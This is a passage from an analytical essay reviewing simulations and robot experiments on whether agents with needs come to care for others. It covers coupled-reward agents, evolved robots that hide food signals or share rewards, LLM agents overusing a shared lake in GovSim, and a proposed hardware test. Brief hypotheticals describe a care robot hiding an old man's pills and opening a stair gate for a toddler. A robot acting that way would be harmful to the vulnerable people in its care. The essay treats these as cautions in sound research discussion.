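This worked well with coupling. In the row of five positions, runs with a trained decoder averaged 2,147 steps in the affective condition. In the full condition, they averaged 2,625 steps when the Possessor observed the Partner's raw expression and 2,812 when it observed the decoded estimate, a difference that could be due to chance. In the cognitive condition, no version averaged more than 368 steps. A Partner that started at its preferred energy and never ate would last about 333 steps, so a Possessor that could read its expression but had no coupling apparently helped it very little.

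More surprisingly, coupled Possessors also helped when their decoder was random and untrained, though they helped less. Runs averaged 1,628 steps in the affective condition and just over 1,100 in the full condition. Yoshida and Man say this result needs more experiments. One possible reason is that even a random decoder's output varies with the Partner's energy, and lowering that output sometimes requires feeding the Partner. With another random decoder, it might require leaving the Partner hungry, which would fit the wide variation between runs.

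The method depends on the two agents expressing hunger in the same way, which a robot and an old man don't. He may go quiet when he is dizzy, and the robot couldn't work out what his silence meant from its own experience of a low battery. It would have to learn what his expressions mean from him, or from data about other people.

### How much the researchers built in

In the food-sharing environment, the main results follow from the rules. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always the best action for a Possessor that considers only its own energy. Information about the Partner doesn't change the Possessor's reward, so a Possessor that learned well would keep eating. But an agent that counts another's hunger as its own has an obvious reason to feed it.

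The experiments mainly show that coupling can work in practice. An ordinary learning algorithm can turn it into a sequence of useful actions, such as fetching food and carrying it to someone, and an agent can learn to estimate the other's need. The experiments don't show an agent acquiring concern that nobody gave it. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an agent that estimates the reward it would get in another agent's place. The designer chooses a "selfishness" setting that determines how much this estimate matters. At 1 the agent considers only its own reward, and at 0 only the other's. The paper treats understanding another agent's situation and acting on that understanding as separate problems.

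The uncoupled agents had almost no selfish reason to help, even though the run ended for both when one starved. Under the reward formula, a well-fed agent whose drive stays the same earns a reward of zero at each step, so it loses nothing if the run stops.

The agents on the open field also had little reason to keep a rescuer alive. They discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so the accidents an agent could expect in future counted for only about 5% as much as one happening now. And because a partner's death ended the run, no agent ever had to go on without one. The field was therefore a weak test of the argument that vulnerable agents will look after others because they may need their help.

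Christov-Moore and colleagues nevertheless cite the simulations as "converging support" for their view that care can come from having a vulnerable body. They report the result accurately, including that the agents helped only when their drives were coupled. They argue that a vulnerable agent first comes to treat reliable partners as part of itself, because it can predict them and its future depends on them, and then looks after them as it looks after itself. The simulations support the second step, but Yoshida and Man built in the first by writing the Partner's drive into the Possessor's.

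Agents without coupling also had needs and could die, but they let their neighbour starve. This is evidence that a body with needs isn't enough to produce care. Christov-Moore and colleagues could fairly reply that they expect cooperation where agents depend on each other heavily, which these agents didn't. That would make the result compatible with their hypothesis, but not evidence for it.

With coupling, the designer must also choose whose needs count and by how much. A robot that gave enough weight to the son's anger could still hide his father's pills.

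### A pet behind a fence

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent frees its pet, although nobody has programmed it to care about the pet. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents aim to do and experience as many different things as possible. At each step, their agent receives a reward of

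$$\alpha H(A \mid s) + \lambda H(S' \mid s, a)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term is high when the agent varies its actions, and the second is high when it can't predict what will happen next. The agent also considers future rewards, so it avoids death, after which nothing varies.

In the simulation, the agent can move around freely and press a lever that opens or closes a fence. The fence confines only the pet, which moves at random. When *λ* is 0, the agent leaves the fence open about half the time and the pet spends most of its time on the side where it started. When *λ* is 1, the same as *α*, the agent leaves the fence open nearly all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of the variety in its actions that using the lever would add, and the pet gains freedom.

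The agent opens the fence because the pet's position is part of what happens next. A pet in the open that is equally likely to make any of nine moves adds ln 9, or about 2.20, to the unpredictability of the next step, but only ln 6, or about 1.79, if it is against a closed fence that blocks three of those moves. The agent would gain just as much by releasing a ball that rolled around at random. In other simulations in the paper, raising *λ* also attracted agents to a room where their moves sent them to random neighbouring squares, although agents that looked further ahead spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food.

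In this simulation, the pet has no needs and nothing outside the fence can hurt it. In a real house, a robot with the same motive might open the stair gate because a toddler who can go anywhere is less predictable. The simulation shows that motives other than concern for another's freedom can lead an agent to free it, so freeing another is weaker evidence of care.

### Robots that hid food and robots that shared it

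Evolution could produce helpful agents without anyone writing helpfulness into their rewards. Researchers in Lausanne have studied this by evolving simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network whose connections are set by 33 genes. The more successful robots pass on their genes, with some mutation and mixing, over hundreds of generations.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) put groups of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for each moment near the food and lost one for each moment near the poison. At most eight robots could feed at once. Each robot could flash a blue light that the others could see.

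At first, the robots flashed blue light at random. As they got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, so the light came to indicate food and attracted competitors. Robots that flashed less near food then did better, and after about 50 generations the population was much less likely to flash near food than near poison.

This is concealment rather than lying, and the robots did not model what other robots would believe. But it resulted from scarcity, shared surroundings and a way to communicate, which might have led to cooperation. The concealment was incomplete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. As blue light became less informative, robots became less attracted to it on average, so flashing near food disadvantaged a robot less and selection against it weakened.

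A later experiment from the same group produced generosity. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, had groups of eight simulated robots push food items to a white wall. When a robot succeeded, its network determined whether it kept the reward or gave it to the other seven. Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, predicts that altruism will spread if

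$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is what the altruist loses, *b* is what others gain, and *r* is how closely the altruist is related to them. If a robot gets one point for keeping a food item and the others get four points in total when it shares, sharing should spread when *r* is above 0.25.

Waibel and colleagues tried five ratios of cost to benefit and five levels of relatedness, which they created by putting clones in the groups. They ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations. Sharing became common whenever relatedness was above the ratio of cost to benefit and rare whenever it was below. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the time on average, as they had at the start.

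Robots don't need to be related to evolve cooperation if each one gains directly from it. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, when the arena held only tokens too heavy for one robot, the robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them. When lighter tokens were available too, unrelated robots pushed those for themselves, while related ones still cooperated on the heavy ones. This supports Cruz's idea that agents who need each other learn to coordinate, but it also shows that they can easily stop when they no longer need to.

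In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) come closer to the situation of two robots that may each need rescuing. They simulated pairs of foraging robots that occasionally got stuck. A stuck robot could eventually free itself, but it got out five times faster if its partner came and stayed beside it, which took time away from the partner's own foraging. Each robot kept the same partner throughout a trial and changed colour when stuck, so its partner could easily see that it needed help.

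Cloned robots evolved to help each other, but unrelated robots helped even less often than robots that couldn't see their partners and could help only by accident. The unrelated robots had apparently evolved to keep away from their partners, perhaps because collisions were harmful. André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a memory of how often their partner had helped them, but the robots still didn't return favours after 2,000 generations.

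André and Nolfi showed that the robots were capable of reciprocity by breeding some that helped only partners that had helped them. Reciprocity survived when the researchers kept adding these robots to a selfish population, but it didn't appear by itself. A selfish robot needed at least 15 separate mutations to become an efficient reciprocator, and the early steps made it worse off. Some half-evolved helpers were so attracted to their partners that they failed to eat.

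These robots would all have gained from rescuing each other, but they never developed the habit. This is a serious problem for the view that shared needs are enough to produce care. However, the explanation applies to evolution by small random changes. A robot that could plan, or that had read about people returning favours, might reach reciprocity without passing through 15 unhelpful stages.

The results about relatives also give the old man little reason to expect help, because a manufacturer's identical robots are like clones. If they evolved as the robots in these studies did, we would expect them to help each other, not him. However, relatedness can be less literal. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that sacrifice some of their own chances of survival for others with which they share learned information. Manufacturers can also choose which robots to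 copy. They could select for kindness to old men, as breeders selected for friendliness in dogs, but then somebody would again have added the care.

### Language models with a shared lake

Unlike these robots, language-model agents don't get hungry, but they have learned from a great deal of human writing about greed and fairness. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tests them with GovSim, a simulation in which a group shares a renewable resource. In one version, the agents are fishermen. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch and then talk as a group. A run lasts 12 months unless the fish stock collapses first.

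Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. Starting with a full lake, five agents can take 10 tonnes each per month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tonnes instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first catch and grow to 80. After the second catch, 20 tonnes remain and grow to 40. The agents then empty the lake in the third month, before they reach their usual 60 tonnes.

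All but the most powerful models in the 2024 study failed to share the resource sustainably, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. When agents couldn't communicate, they overused the resource by 22%. Agents lasted four months longer when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

The prompt behind this last result may have helped mainly by doing a calculation for the agents, rather than by improving their morals. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the prompt's wording, which tells each agent the specific amount above which the resource will shrink if everyone takes more. *Cooperate or Collapse* itself suggests that the agents failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of greedy actions. If so, they had almost the opposite problem to the uncoupled Possessor, which could see that its Partner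 was starving but had no reason to help.

The survival rate of 54% describes models from 2024, and current ones are much better at planning, so it is a poor guide to how they would do. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the simulation, with groups of three or five agents, and varies the relationships between them. Every agent in a group uses the same model, so that a more capable agent can't dominate or exploit the rest. But copies of one model may find it easier to cooperate than a robot and a person would.

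Better scores would show that agents can share a lake, but not that they care about each other, since each agent benefits if there are fish next month. A more revealing version of the test would include a fisherman who was ill, could never fish again and had nothing to trade. Agents might well feed him, having learned from human writing that people should. That would not be evidence that having needs produces care, because the agents have no needs of their own.

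### A test with physical robots

An experiment on physical robots could distinguish between these explanations. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* notes that running hundreds of generations on hardware isn't practical, but its researchers had found in earlier work that behaviour from simulation performed similarly on real robots. Engineers could therefore train robots in simulation first and then let them continue learning in a real room. The real room matters because the argument from embodiment is about agents that the world can harm in unexpected ways, and a simulator includes only the kinds of damage that somebody thought of.

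The robots would have batteries that run down, parts that wear out and slightly too few chargers. Occasionally one would tip over, and another could use time and energy to push it upright. A robot that stayed down for too long would be out of the experiment permanently, with no backup, and the others would carry on without it. Unlike the agents in Yoshida and Man's field, the remaining robots could then learn what losing a partner was like. They would also need to look far enough ahead for that loss to matter.

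The researchers would compare four groups:

| | No coupling | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable robots** | Rewards depend only on the robot's own condition | Another robot's condition also counts |
| **Protected robots** | Rewards come from a task, such as collecting blocks | Another robot's condition also counts |

Protected robots would have constant power and automatic repairs, but some of their neighbours in each group would still need help. Robots would receive a direct reward for helping only through coupling.

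Once the robots had learned to live together, the researchers would permanently disable one robot's ability to help, in a way the others could detect, and keep tipping it over. If the vulnerable robots without coupling had never helped, their needs would have produced neither care nor trade. If they had helped but gradually stopped, they had been trading favours. If they kept helping at a cost to themselves, long after they could have learned that they would get nothing in return, their shared predicament would have produced something much closer to care.

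Two controls would rule out simpler explanations for the helping. A dummy that tipped over but needed nothing would show whether the robots set any fallen object upright. Hiding the fallen robot from the others' cameras, as André and Nolfi did in simulation, would show how often the others helped by accident.

The protected robots would show whether helping requires a vulnerable body. If coupling made them help as reliably as the vulnerable ones, engineers could add the coupling and leave out the fragile body. If vulnerable robots responded to needs that protected ones missed, for example by slowing down for a robot with worn wheels, the body would be helping them notice those needs, even though it hadn't produced the motive to help.

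A single negative result would be evidence only against the learning method and conditions tested, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with different levels of scarcity and dependence. They should also include someone whose body and ways of showing distress differ from the robots'. Eventually that should be a person, such as the old man, whose position is much like the disabled robot's.
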